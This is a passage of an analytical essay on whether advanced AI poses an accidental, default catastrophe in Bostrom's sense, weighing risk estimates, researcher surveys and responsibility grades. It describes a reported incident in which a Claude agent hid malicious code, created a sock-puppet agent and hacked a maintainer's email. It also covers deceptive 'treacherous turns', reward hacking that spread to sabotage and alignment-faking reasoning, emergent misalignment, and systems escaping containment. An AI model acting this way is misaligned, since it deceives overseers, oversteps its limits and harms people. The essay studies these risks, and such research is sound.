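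The formula also matters when a developer claims that a particular system is safe. Suppose a company argues, sincerely and after the usual checks, that its new system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. Because nobody has much experience with such arguments, suppose also that this one has a 10 percent chance of being flawed, and that the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if it is. These numbers are only illustrative, but they make the total risk about 1 percent, ten thousand times the company's figure. Coordinated developers who would accept a risk of up to one in a thousand would release the system if they relied on the company's figure, but not if they used the total risk. A company that treats an estimate that assumes its argument is sound as the total risk could therefore make the mistake that defines a Type-0 case.

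AI also lacks a natural record of past trials. Cosmic rays have been colliding and stars have been heating nitrogen for billions of years, but advanced AI systems have never occurred in nature. The systems that companies have released provide some record, but it is short and covers only systems weaker than the ones people worry about.

Unlike the physicists, who could not test ignition on a small atmosphere, AI developers can train a weak system, look for misaligned behavior and try to correct it while the stakes are low. Ord and colleagues suggest two ways to check any estimate of catastrophic risk, and AI developers can use both. The first is similar to testing weak systems. If a theory also predicts smaller and more common accidents, people can compare those predictions with what happens. The second is to set a "red" team, which tries to demonstrate a danger, against a "blue" team, which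 tries to assess the risk objectively.

Bethe was confident that the atmosphere would not ignite, partly because the particles involved had lower energies than those physicists normally used in the laboratory. He thought it safe to extrapolate downwards with well-tested theory, but warned that new phenomena would certainly turn up at higher energies. AI developers face the harder task of extrapolating upwards, from systems they have studied to more capable ones they have not.

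They also have to do it repeatedly. Bethe wanted a detailed new analysis before each test of an improved bomb, even though he expected all of them to be safe. Häggström observes that if every new AI release carried a 2 percent risk of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after a few dozen releases.

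## Whether advanced AI leads to catastrophe by default

It is less clear which technology is in question with AI than it was for physicists worried that a bomb or a collider could cause accidental devastation. People who disagree about whether AI leads to catastrophe by default are sometimes talking about different technologies, so it helps to specify the technology first.

### Choosing what to classify

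We should describe the AI technology in the terms its developers would use when they decide to go ahead. Nobody sets out to build "misaligned superintelligence", and defining the technology that way makes it pass the default test almost automatically, because the defect is part of the definition. Bostrom's strangelet example avoids this problem by classifying the physics experiment, not the strange matter that it turns out to make.

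"Advanced AI" meets that requirement, but the term covers everything from chatbots to programs that predict the shapes of proteins. Companies have released many such systems, and none has come close to killing 15 percent of humanity. Anyone who thinks catastrophe is the default must mean something narrower, usually systems much more capable than these.

A better candidate is superintelligence made with current training methods. Bostrom uses "technology" in its broadest sense, in which ideas and procedures can be black balls as well as machines, so a training method counts as a technology. Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, and their developers would recognize this description of their work.

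| Technology | Is devastation the default? |
|---|---|
| Misaligned superintelligence | Almost by definition, but no developer intends to build it |
| Superintelligence made with current training methods | Disputed, and the answer depends on what goals training produces |
| AI that plans, and outperforms the best humans at tasks such as research or political strategy | Probably not, though the risk is serious |
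| Advanced AI of every kind | No, judging by the systems released so far |

### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superhuman AI, make the best-known case for catastrophe by default in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book's central claim is that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. This claim is close to Type-0 because, as "anyone" in the title implies, the disaster does not depend on who builds the system or why. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reject the book's conclusion but call the book the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom.

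The argument starts from the fact that developers train modern AI instead of programming its goals, so a system's goals are a by-product of training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes. Humans ended up wanting things like sweet food and sex, which used to go along with survival and reproduction, rather than wanting to pass on as many genes as possible, and they later invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. An AI may likewise acquire preferences that go along with good scores during training but no longer do so once it has more options. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* quotes the prediction in Yudkowsky and Soares's book that AI development will end in a superintelligence with "strange and alien preferences".

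Hardly anyone disputes that developers cannot set an AI's goals directly. The comparison with evolution is weaker, because evolution had no way to give early humans the concept of genetic fitness, whereas language models learn concepts like honesty and harm from human writing. Developers can also notice a bad tendency and train against it. We can conclude that nobody can guarantee a system's goals, but not that the goals will usually be bad.

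Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence's strange goals would almost never be compatible with human survival. Whatever it wants, it can probably get more of it with more energy and materials, which humans also use, and it is safer if humans can't switch it off or build a rival. Keeping billions of people alive and free is also unlikely to be the most efficient way to satisfy a preference that isn't specifically about people. The idea that agents with very different final goals would have similar reasons to acquire power is called instrumental convergence.

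Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the case for AI catastrophe rests on a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, and that none of the leading defenses establishes a strong enough version. Power would plausibly help with most goals, but a catastrophe requires AI systems to actually seek it, on a scale that disempowers humanity, despite everything else they have learned. Similarly, money is useful for nearly anything a person might want, yet most people do not rob banks. Some fear getting caught, which might not worry a superintelligence, but others think robbery is wrong. The fact that most *possible* goals are dangerous is also weak evidence that trained systems will have dangerous goals, because training does not pick goals at random.

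Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a single gap in a superintelligence's scruples is enough for catastrophe, because it would consider a vast number of plans, including many that no trainer imagined, and would tend to find the ones its scruples fail to exclude. This reply is strong if the system searches hard for the best way to reach some long-term goal, but much weaker if the system mostly does what people ask and behaves oddly only in odd situations. A system can have many alien traits and still lack the one that would lead it to seize power. Which kind of system current methods will produce is partly an empirical question.

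*If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* objects that human values also change over generations, so an argument that treats every departure from present values as a disaster would have to count our own descendants' values as one too. This seems a fair objection to the claim that a future run by AI would be worthless, but a weaker one to the claim that the AI would kill everyone, which is the claim that matters for Type-0.

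On this view, good intentions do not help, because they reach the system only through training, and well-meaning companies use much the same methods as careless ones. *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity?* likewise argues that disaster is likely even if the people who build and deploy the systems mean well. In late 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that Anthropic had a serious chance of causing human extinction or disempowerment, or of playing an important role in it, despite its staff's good intentions. But intentions do affect how long a company tests a system and whether it stops when the results look bad. If alignment is difficult but possible, a conscientious developer has better odds than a careless one. If current methods practically never work, good intentions can help only by persuading the developer to stop.

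Yudkowsky and Soares make two more claims to argue that the outcome would be fatal and not just bad. The first is that humanity would lose a conflict with a superintelligence. They hold that we can know this without knowing how it would happen, just as we can predict that a chess engine will beat an amateur without predicting its moves. The second is that developers get no second attempt, because they can practice only on systems too weak to take over, and their methods then have to work on the first system that is strong enough.

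A review in Lawfare considers the book's thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The third question deserves more attention. If capabilities rise gradually, developers can learn from systems only slightly weaker than the first dangerous one, but if capabilities jump, they have to rely on what they learned from much weaker systems. In *More Was Possible*, Collier complains that the book does not fully explain some of its premises, and Barnett and colleagues think it offers too little evidence.

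*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* makes a version of the argument that does not assume AI vastly smarter than people. It considers AI that carries out projects that take many people several years. It argues that such work requires pursuing goals robustly, that training on behavior cannot specify those goals precisely, and that an agent capable of the work is hard to supervise or contain without making it less useful. This version avoids some guesswork about superintelligence but still depends on the disputed claim that imprecisely specified goals lead to dangerous ones.

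### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith thinks the risk is serious but does not treat catastrophe as the default. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) splits the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070. They concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research and political strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

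| Premise | Probability given the earlier premises | Running product | Running product if such systems are feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 100% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 80% |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 32% |
| 4. Some released systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 21% |
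| 5. The power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% | 7.9% |

The full multiplication is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5 percent. The last column is not Carlsmith's. It takes the first premise as given, because the Type-0 test asks what happens once the technology exists. A person who doubted that such systems would arrive by 2070 might still think they would be deadly on arrival. Removing that doubt raises the figure only to about 8 percent. Some of this 8 percent also comes from developers who release a system knowing it may be misaligned, which would not be an accident in Bostrom's sense.

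Carlsmith was most doubtful about premises 3 and 5. He thought it would be very difficult to make a system that would not seek power in any circumstances, but perhaps much easier to make one that does not seek it in the circumstances it actually encounters. Damage of $1 trillion, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is also far short of the disempowerment of humanity.

The table also helps to locate the disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares. Suppose someone convinced by their book raises premises 3, 4 and 5 to 95 percent and leaves the others unchanged. The figure in the last column then rises from 8 percent to about 65 percent, and catastrophe becomes the most likely outcome. So the dispute is mostly about whether developers will tend to produce misaligned systems, and whether anyone will stop them.

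In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10 percent, but he did not publish new figures for the individual premises, so we cannot redo the multiplication. In 2025 he gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology would destroy the entire future of the human species. That could mean anything from 10 to 99 percent, so it does not commit him to thinking catastrophe more likely than not. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the original premises, the result ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. Rohin Shah, who reviewed the report for the Alignment Newsletter, first got 3 percent and then revised it to about 4. Shah was a little more optimistic about possible remedies, but regarded the difference from Carlsmith's 5 percent as tiny compared with the overall uncertainty.

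The method itself may bias the estimate downward. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise tends to lower the result. Someone who gives each of six premises 90 percent ends up at 53 percent. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* adds that the premises encourage readers to ask whether a particular system will take over, when safety requires that no developer anywhere releases one that does. Carlsmith acknowledged several of these problems and added reformulations with fewer premises. He also noted that catastrophe could happen even if some premises are false, so the product is a lower bound. These are reasons to think 5 percent is too low. But for catastrophe to be the default, the correction would have to be several times larger than the one Carlsmith is known to have made in 2022.

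### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the view of AI behind both estimates. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to transform society much as electricity did, over decades, with people remaining in control. Factories took a long time to benefit from electricity because owners had to reorganize them around it. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI faces similar delays, particularly in work where mistakes are dangerous and regulators want evidence of safety.

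Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI's capabilities from its power. A very capable system can still control nothing unless people connect it to bank accounts, laboratories or weapons. Before anyone let it make important decisions, it would have to work reliably where less is at stake, and a system that badly misunderstood its instructions would fail there. They still expect accidents, and favor making society more resilient to them over relying entirely on aligning each model. On this view, advanced AI would be one of Bostrom's gray balls.

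This describes well how a hospital or a power company adopts software. It fits AI companies less well, because they can use a new system for their own research long before any hospital would trust it. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) also expect growing economic and strategic pressure to use AI in high-stakes settings and to give it wider permissions. Slow adoption protects people only while somebody is willing to accept the delay. Low-stakes trials also tell us less about a system that behaves well because it knows it is being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, though an important one. But their case against catastrophe by default gets stronger the slower adoption turns out to be, since people would have more time to find and fix failures.

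### Whether current training yields cooperative systems

A more optimistic position is that present methods already work. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* points out that models sometimes learn to cheat on their training tasks, but that this did not lead to a great deal of cheating in use, as the classic account of misalignment predicts it should have. The post also says that no one had observed models scheming to take over the world.

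One objection is that those models were too weak to take over, so a misaligned one had no reason to try. The post replies that they were also too weak to hide such plans in the reasoning they write out before answering, so if they had been scheming, somebody would have seen it. The lack of visible scheming is evidence against misalignment, and people who count every alarming experiment as evidence for misalignment should count reassuring results too. But those models wrote their reasoning down and could not disguise it. A transcript without scheming becomes weaker evidence as models can work out more without writing it down, so the observation is most reliable for weaker systems, which were never the main worry.

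If current methods do work on systems about as capable as people, those systems might solve the harder problem themselves. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that these systems could do more alignment research in a few months than the whole field has done. They could start by aligning a slightly more capable successor that people can still trust, much as human developers did with them, and work up to superintelligence from there.

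This is a serious answer to the claim that developers get no second attempt, because it replaces one large jump with many small steps. But it requires each generation to pass on its good behavior. If each handover had an independent 97 percent chance of success, a chain of twenty would succeed only about 54 percent of the time. People could recover from a failed handover if they noticed it and went back a step. Carlsmith thinks help from AI may be humanity's best hope, unless alignment turns out to be easier than expected. He still finds the plan nowhere near good enough, because people will struggle to check the research and the systems that produce it may be working against them.

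### Correcting failures after release

AI developers would often have a chance to fix their mistakes, which is among the best reasons to doubt that catastrophe is the default. Physicists would have had no such chance if a nuclear bomb had ignited the nitrogen in the atmosphere. Carlsmith finds it plausible that released AI systems will steal money, seize infrastructure or manipulate large numbers of people, and that humans will contain these failures even as they become more serious. Companies might then recall products, and governments might pass laws. A frightening enough incident could lead to an international ban that would have seemed impossible a year earlier. Nuclear technology provides rough precedents. Accidents contributed to a decline in nuclear power in countries like the United States, and nuclear weapons have spread less than Carlsmith thinks he would have predicted in 1950.

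Correction might still fail. If AI does much of AI research, capabilities could increase faster than governments and companies can respond. Developers who adopt a safe method are at a disadvantage if it costs more or makes their systems less useful. A misaligned system with long-term goals may have reason to behave well for years after release, until seizing power is worth the risk of being caught. The *Summary* of Carlsmith's shorter paper on the subject notes that retraining a system that misbehaves may only teach it to avoid detection more carefully.

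Even imperfect correction counts against a Type-0 verdict. Suppose an AI system causes a disaster that kills a million people, and investigators find out why. The death toll is far below Bostrom's threshold for devastation, but every responsible developer now knows about the danger. If a later system of the same kind devastates civilization, its developers will find it hard to say that the risk was hidden. The clearest Type-0 case for AI is therefore one in which the first serious failure devastates civilization, either because capabilities jumped or because earlier systems concealed the problem.

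### How far "default" can stretch

A 10 percent risk of losing civilization is appalling, but at those odds catastrophe is not the default outcome. Someone who plays one round of Russian roulette with a six-shot revolver has about a 17 percent chance of dying, so even that player usually survives. Bostrom introduces Type-0 as "technology-fated" accidental devastation, which suggests a probability much closer to certainty.

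Häggström observed that repeated releases can make catastrophe the default outcome even when the risk is modest, but this holds only if the risk applies to each system separately. Carlsmith's figures already cover everything released by 2070, so compounding them would be a mistake.

Bostrom's threshold is also lower than the outcome in Carlsmith's final premise. The threshold now amounts to more than 1.2 billion deaths or about $500 trillion of lost output, based on world GDP of roughly $100 trillion a year when Carlsmith wrote. Premise 4 requires only $1 trillion of damage, while premise 5 requires the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone, which is surely at least as bad as Bostrom's threshold. On Carlsmith's original numbers, the chance that misaligned power-seeking devastates civilization once such systems are feasible must therefore be between 8 and 21 percent. The lower threshold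 makes a real difference, but even 21 percent is too low to make devastation the default.

Stix and colleagues describe events that might fall in this gap. They divide loss of control into three degrees. A "deviation" is fairly easy to contain, a "bounded" loss does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, and a "strict" loss ends in human extinction. The worst bounded losses could cross Bostrom's threshold even if humanity recovered. Stix and colleagues think society will very probably face a threat of losing control eventually. But bounded losses also include events far below Bostrom's threshold, so this forecast does not show that devastation is likely.

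What counts as "default" also depends on what we assume people will do to prevent disaster. *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity?* calls disaster likely "in the absence of specific countermeasures". That could be true even if the countermeasures are easy and every developer takes them. Carlsmith's estimate has the opposite problem, because it accounts for everything people might do, including global emergency measures. A low estimate might only mean that humanity will make an extraordinary effort.

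The relevant probability for Type-0 is the chance of catastrophe if normally responsible developers take only their usual precautions, and none of these estimates isolates it. This probability can also change over time, unlike the physical facts about nitrogen. If companies routinely used a training method that reliably produced cooperative systems, superintelligence would no longer lead to devastation by default, although it would still be dangerous if a developer did not use the method.

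## What about alignment failure was foreseen and what was not

Even if advanced AI led to catastrophe by default, it would be a Type-0 vulnerability only if the danger were also hidden from the people who release it. The danger could be hidden from them despite published warnings, because a developer can know that misalignment happens without knowing how it arises, and can know both without realizing that the system it is about to release is misaligned.

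*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports Paul Christiano's account of a 2026 incident in an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent running Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. When the person who maintained the code got in the way, the agent hid what it had done, created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the request, and hacked the maintainer's email. Researchers had long predicted that a machine with a goal might treat people as obstacles. They understood much less about what in a system's training makes it do so, and they had no theory that would have let them predict this behavior from this model on this task.

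### Warnings since 1951

Alan Turing predicted in a 1951 talk that thinking machines would soon outstrip human abilities, and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. He said little about why their aims would differ from ours. The mathematician Norbert Wiener took up that question in 1960, and his answer was close to the modern idea of misalignment. He warned that if people give a goal to a machine that works too fast for them to interfere with, they had better be quite sure it is the goal they really want.

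Later writers explained why the problem might escape notice until it was too late. In a 2008 essay on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky imagined training a system on pictures of smiling faces so that it would learn to make people happy. It might seem to work in the laboratory, but a far more powerful version could fill the world with microscopic smiley faces. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) added the "treacherous turn", in which a misaligned system deliberately deceives its developers by cooperating until they can no longer switch it off.

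By 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with many of the best-known scientists in the field, had signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (quoted in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 2025).

The warnings became more urgent in November 2026, when Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Christiano helped invent the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he began by saying there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue goals and make the decisions, as humans do today, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the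 US military. He put the risk for the coming year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, admitted at the same event that he and his peers had assumed throughout their careers that it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people. He now thinks that superintelligence is closer than he had believed, and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. Wiener's article was available for nearly all of those careers. So the possibility of this kind of failure has been public since 1960 at the latest, but many capable people sincerely thought it remote.

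### How likely AI researchers think it is

Surveys indicate roughly how many researchers take the danger seriously. Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. The experts put the chance that superhuman AI would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity at about one in three. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* summarizes a larger survey from 2016, in which the median AI researcher gave a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. Forty-eight percent wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing the risks, and 12 percent wanted less.

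A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers included a question on how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer was again 5 percent among the 1,321 people who answered this version of the question. The mean was 16.2 percent because a minority gave much higher figures.

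The wording may have influenced the answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports computer scientist Thomas Dietterich's objection that the questions presuppose that AI is an existential risk. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that avoided this problem by asking over 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Existential threats were not their main concern. The two results are compatible, since someone can believe in a 5 percent chance of extinction and still worry more about misinformation. But they suggest that many researchers gave a probability of extinction when asked but otherwise thought little about it.

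Respondents to more recent surveys seem more worried, though these surveys ask about different things. In 2026, researchers consulted 272 specialists from 37 countries, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) reports that the specialists gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. However, "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and Bostrom's threshold for devastation is more than a thousand times higher in deaths. More than half of the AI researchers in the newest survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems, as Sandle reported in November in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic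 risk* (2026).

A 5 percent risk is large for the coordination test. By the earlier inequality, well-coordinated developers go ahead only if *q*, their estimate of the risk, is below *B*/*D*. To go ahead, someone who takes the median researcher's view would have to think that using AI now, instead of waiting until it is safer, is worth more than a twentieth of what humanity would lose by going extinct, and very few people would say so after thinking about it.

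This doesn't yet rule out Type-0. The 5 percent covers every future AI system, whoever builds it, and includes deliberate misuse. A developer could accept the figure and honestly believe that its own next product adds almost nothing to it. Most of the researchers surveyed also have no say in what the leading companies release.

Some low estimates of the risk may reflect a lack of study. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many machine learning experts had little exposure to basic AI safety ideas, and that those least familiar with them were the least concerned. Only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence. The causation could run either way, since people who are already worried are more likely to read about safety. But a developer who rates the risk as negligible without examining the main argument for it has not taken ordinary care.

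### Surprises about how misalignment arises

Specialists have been much worse at predicting how training produces misalignment. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave on one narrow task makes it misbehave on many others. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) notes that Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident.

Betley and colleagues published the experiment in 2025. They took models that companies had already trained to be helpful and harmless, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, and trained them further on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't tell the user. They then asked the models questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, the retrained GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original almost never did. These answers included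 dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave humans.

There is some evidence that other researchers would not have predicted it. Before publishing, the team showed colleagues a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. Owain Evans, who led the group, reported that the colleagues found the real results highly surprising. The poll was informal, but it is better evidence than people's memories of what they expected, because the colleagues did not know which results were real when they answered.

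The control experiments suggest an explanation. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how the effect did not appear when the models learned from secure code, or from insecure code with a stated educational purpose. The educational code was just as flawed, so the flaws alone can't have caused the change. The two insecure versions differed in the kind of character who would write the code. A language model learns to imitate many sorts of people from human writing, and examples of secret sabotage may make it more likely to imitate a malicious one in other contexts too.

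Later work supports this account. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that researchers have found features inside models that correspond to such personas and cause the effect. They have also found that a broad change of persona is an easier solution for the model than misbehaving only in the narrow area the examples came from. The training data need not be harmful. Betley and others found that training a model on outdated bird names could change its apparent identity in unrelated conversations.

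Researchers can now partly predict the effect as well. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) recorded models' internal activity on the test questions before the narrow training and used it to predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for such broad generalization as still contested. It also cites evidence that the measured amount of misalignment shifts substantially when different judges score the same answers, and that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. The effect is robust across model families, sizes and training methods.

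Nobody would sell an assistant trained on sabotaged code, so could this happen in practice? A late 2025 Anthropic study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues addressed that question by examining reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating, for example by making a program exit early so that its tests appear to pass. The researchers gave a model documents describing such tricks, then trained it on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training process that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. As the researchers expected, the model learned to cheat.

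At about the time it learned to cheat, the model also scored worse on measures of misalignment unrelated to its training tasks. When the researchers asked it to work on code for an AI safety project, it tried to sabotage the code 12 percent of the time. When they asked about its goals, roughly half of its responses included private reasoning about how to appear aligned. Standard safety training made the model behave well in ordinary conversation, but much of the misalignment remained when it worked as an agent.

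The remedy fits the persona explanation. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider misalignment disappeared. As in the educational version of the insecure code, an innocent reason for the behavior kept it from spreading. This study is closer than Betley's to how companies build their products, though the researchers made cheating more likely by supplying the documents.

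The third surprise has held up less well. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported "subliminal learning", in which one model passes a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data. They told a teacher model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed everything except the numbers. They then trained a student copy of the original model on these sequences. After training, the student named owls as its favorite animal about 60 percent of the time, up from about 12 percent. Misaligned teachers could pass on misalignment in the same way, so checking training data for objectionable content might not be enough.

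Cloud and colleagues also offered a mathematical explanation. If teacher and student start from the same internal settings, a small enough step toward imitating the teacher on any subject may move the student closer to the teacher's other traits and will not move it further away. The effect was mostly absent when the two models had different origins.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning depends on LoRA, a training method that takes less computation because it leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. The add-on's "rank" determines how much it can learn. They repeated the experiment with several animals on the model Qwen, which named wolves 9 percent of the time before training. After training on numbers produced by a teacher model that loved wolves, Qwen named them 21 percent of the time at rank 8, 50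 percent at rank 32 and 22 percent at rank 256. When they trained the whole model instead of an add-on, the transmission disappeared.

The effect also depended on the opening instructions. At rank 8, a student whose instructions called it ChatGPT during both training and testing named wolves 98 percent of the time, but the same student named them about 1 percent of the time when the test instructions called it Qwen. So the effect may matter little to a company that trains whole models. But Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in larger models from OpenAI. OpenAI does not publish how its training service works, so the explanation may not cover every case.

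These experiments show that the way a system becomes misaligned is hidden, but they do not show that misalignment itself is a hidden risk. A developer who knows this should be more worried, because every such surprise is a reason to raise what Ord and colleagues, writing about physics, call *P*(not *A*), the chance that an argument for a system's safety is flawed. AI developers can read about three occasions on which training did something that specialists did not expect, whereas the designers of Castle Bravo had no comparable warning about lithium-7.

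Publication also changes what counts as ordinary care. A company that accidentally produced emergent misalignment in 2024 could hardly have known better, but a company that now trains a model on sabotaged or dishonest work without checking for wider effects is ignoring a well-known result.

### From unforeseeable to reckless

A developer's knowledge of a danger usually falls into one of four grades. The danger may have been unforeseeable, meaning no feasible investigation would have revealed it. The developer may have missed a foreseeable danger, which is negligence if ordinary care would have revealed it. The developer may have foreseen the danger but underestimated it. Or the developer may have knowingly run a substantial risk, which is recklessness.

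To see which grades are compatible with Type-0, let *c* be the risk a developer would estimate after taking ordinary care. As before, *q* is the developer's actual estimate, and *B*/*D* is the highest risk that well-coordinated developers would accept. The true probability of devastation is close to 1 in every row, since otherwise the technology would fail the test of default outcome.

| What the developer knows | Estimates | Compatible with Type-0? |
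|---|---|---|
| Unforeseeable danger | *q* and *c* both below *B*/*D* | Yes |
| Foreseeable but missed (negligence) | *q* below *B*/*D*, *c* above it | No |
| Foreseen but underestimated | *q* below *B*/*D*, *c* on either side | Yes, if *c* is also below *B*/*D* |
| Knowingly run (recklessness) | *q* above *B*/*D* | No |

Suppose *B*/*D* is one in a thousand. A developer who skips the usual tests and guesses that the risk is one in 100,000 is negligent if those tests would have raised the estimate to one in ten. A developer who does all the usual tests, thinks hard about misalignment and estimates one in 10,000 could be a Type-0 case. A third developer who estimates one in fifty and releases the system has also badly underestimated the danger, but the release is reckless because one in fifty is already far above *B*/*D*.

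A Type-0 vulnerability requires only a danger that ordinary care would miss, even if the danger was foreseeable. The category could therefore still apply to AI misalignment, which is very hard to call unforeseeable after seventy-five years of warnings.

ARCHES, by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, divides the possibilities differently. It concerns "prepotent" AI, which would transform the world at least as much as humanity has and which people could not stop. It distinguishes five ways humanity might come to deploy a prepotent system that it cannot survive. In the first, no single team is primarily responsible for developing the system. In the other four, one team is. That team may fail to recognize that the system is or will become prepotent, or it may recognize this but fail to see that the system is misaligned. If it recognizes both, the system may be deployed without its permission, or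 the team may deploy it voluntarily.

Unrecognized prepotence and unrecognized misalignment can each fall under any of the first three grades. Critch and Krueger's examples of unrecognized prepotence include developers who never tried to assess the system's power and developers who had the information but paid too little attention, both of whom sound negligent. But other developers in the examples were informed and attentive and still could not work out what would happen, so they could be a Type-0 case. A team that fails to recognize misalignment could also be a Type-0 case if the system deceived the team in a way that normal checks would miss.

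Involuntary deployment is harder to grade. In one example, a well-meaning team suspects that its system is dangerous and studies it under security measures, which then fail. The team knew about the misalignment but misjudged its containment, so the grade depends on how likely it thought an escape was and whether normal precautions would have prevented one. Critch and Krueger compare an accidental release to a nuclear plant meltdown, where someone is responsible but nobody did it on purpose.

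Voluntary deployment mostly corresponds to recklessness or worse. The examples are people indifferent to human survival, a military or terrorist group that hopes to control the system, and developers persuaded by morally confusing arguments. They don't include an ordinary company that goes ahead despite thinking there is a 10 percent chance of disaster. Critch and Krueger's questions have yes-or-no answers, so it is unclear whether such a company has "recognized" the misalignment. Comparing *q* with *B*/*D* resolves this, because at 10 percent the company knows enough to stop. Critch and Krueger treat unsafe races separately, as a social condition that makes every kind of deployment failure more likely.

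The grades are hard to apply when no single team was responsible. Critch and Krueger imagine one group running a powerful system that lacks some key ability, and another group publishing an algorithm that supplies it. Each group might have reasonably estimated the risk from its own work. But some members might also have foreseen what the combination would do and carried on because of local incentives, which is a failure to coordinate.

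### The dispute over the word "accident"

Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objects to calling such disasters accidents. He argues that most of the existential risk from AI is "structural", like the risk from climate change. He expects developers to deploy AI recklessly and negligently unless regulation prevents it, as he would expect with any technology whose harms fall mainly on other people. In his view, calling the result an accident makes it sound unpredictable and excuses people who should have known better, some of whom almost certainly did. He also rejects "misuse", because it suggests that someone intended the disaster, and practically nobody wants to destroy the world.

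Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) introduced the idea of structural risk in *Thinking About Risks From AI* because they wanted analysts to look beyond the last step before a disaster. They discuss the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would have made the crash look like an unforeseen technical failure. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had deliberately turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to its competitors. That finding moves the crash from the top of the scale toward the bottom. An AI catastrophe that looked like Type-0 at first might also be reclassified, if people survived to investigate it.

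Several researchers defended the word "accident" in the replies to Krueger's post. John Wentworth said it made him think of a painfully obvious risk that nobody mitigated, which is how industrial accidents usually happen. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was the term that sounded like an excuse, because it suggests that no particular person or organization did anything wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that people would otherwise think developers only need to be more careful, and would overlook the incentives to be less careful.

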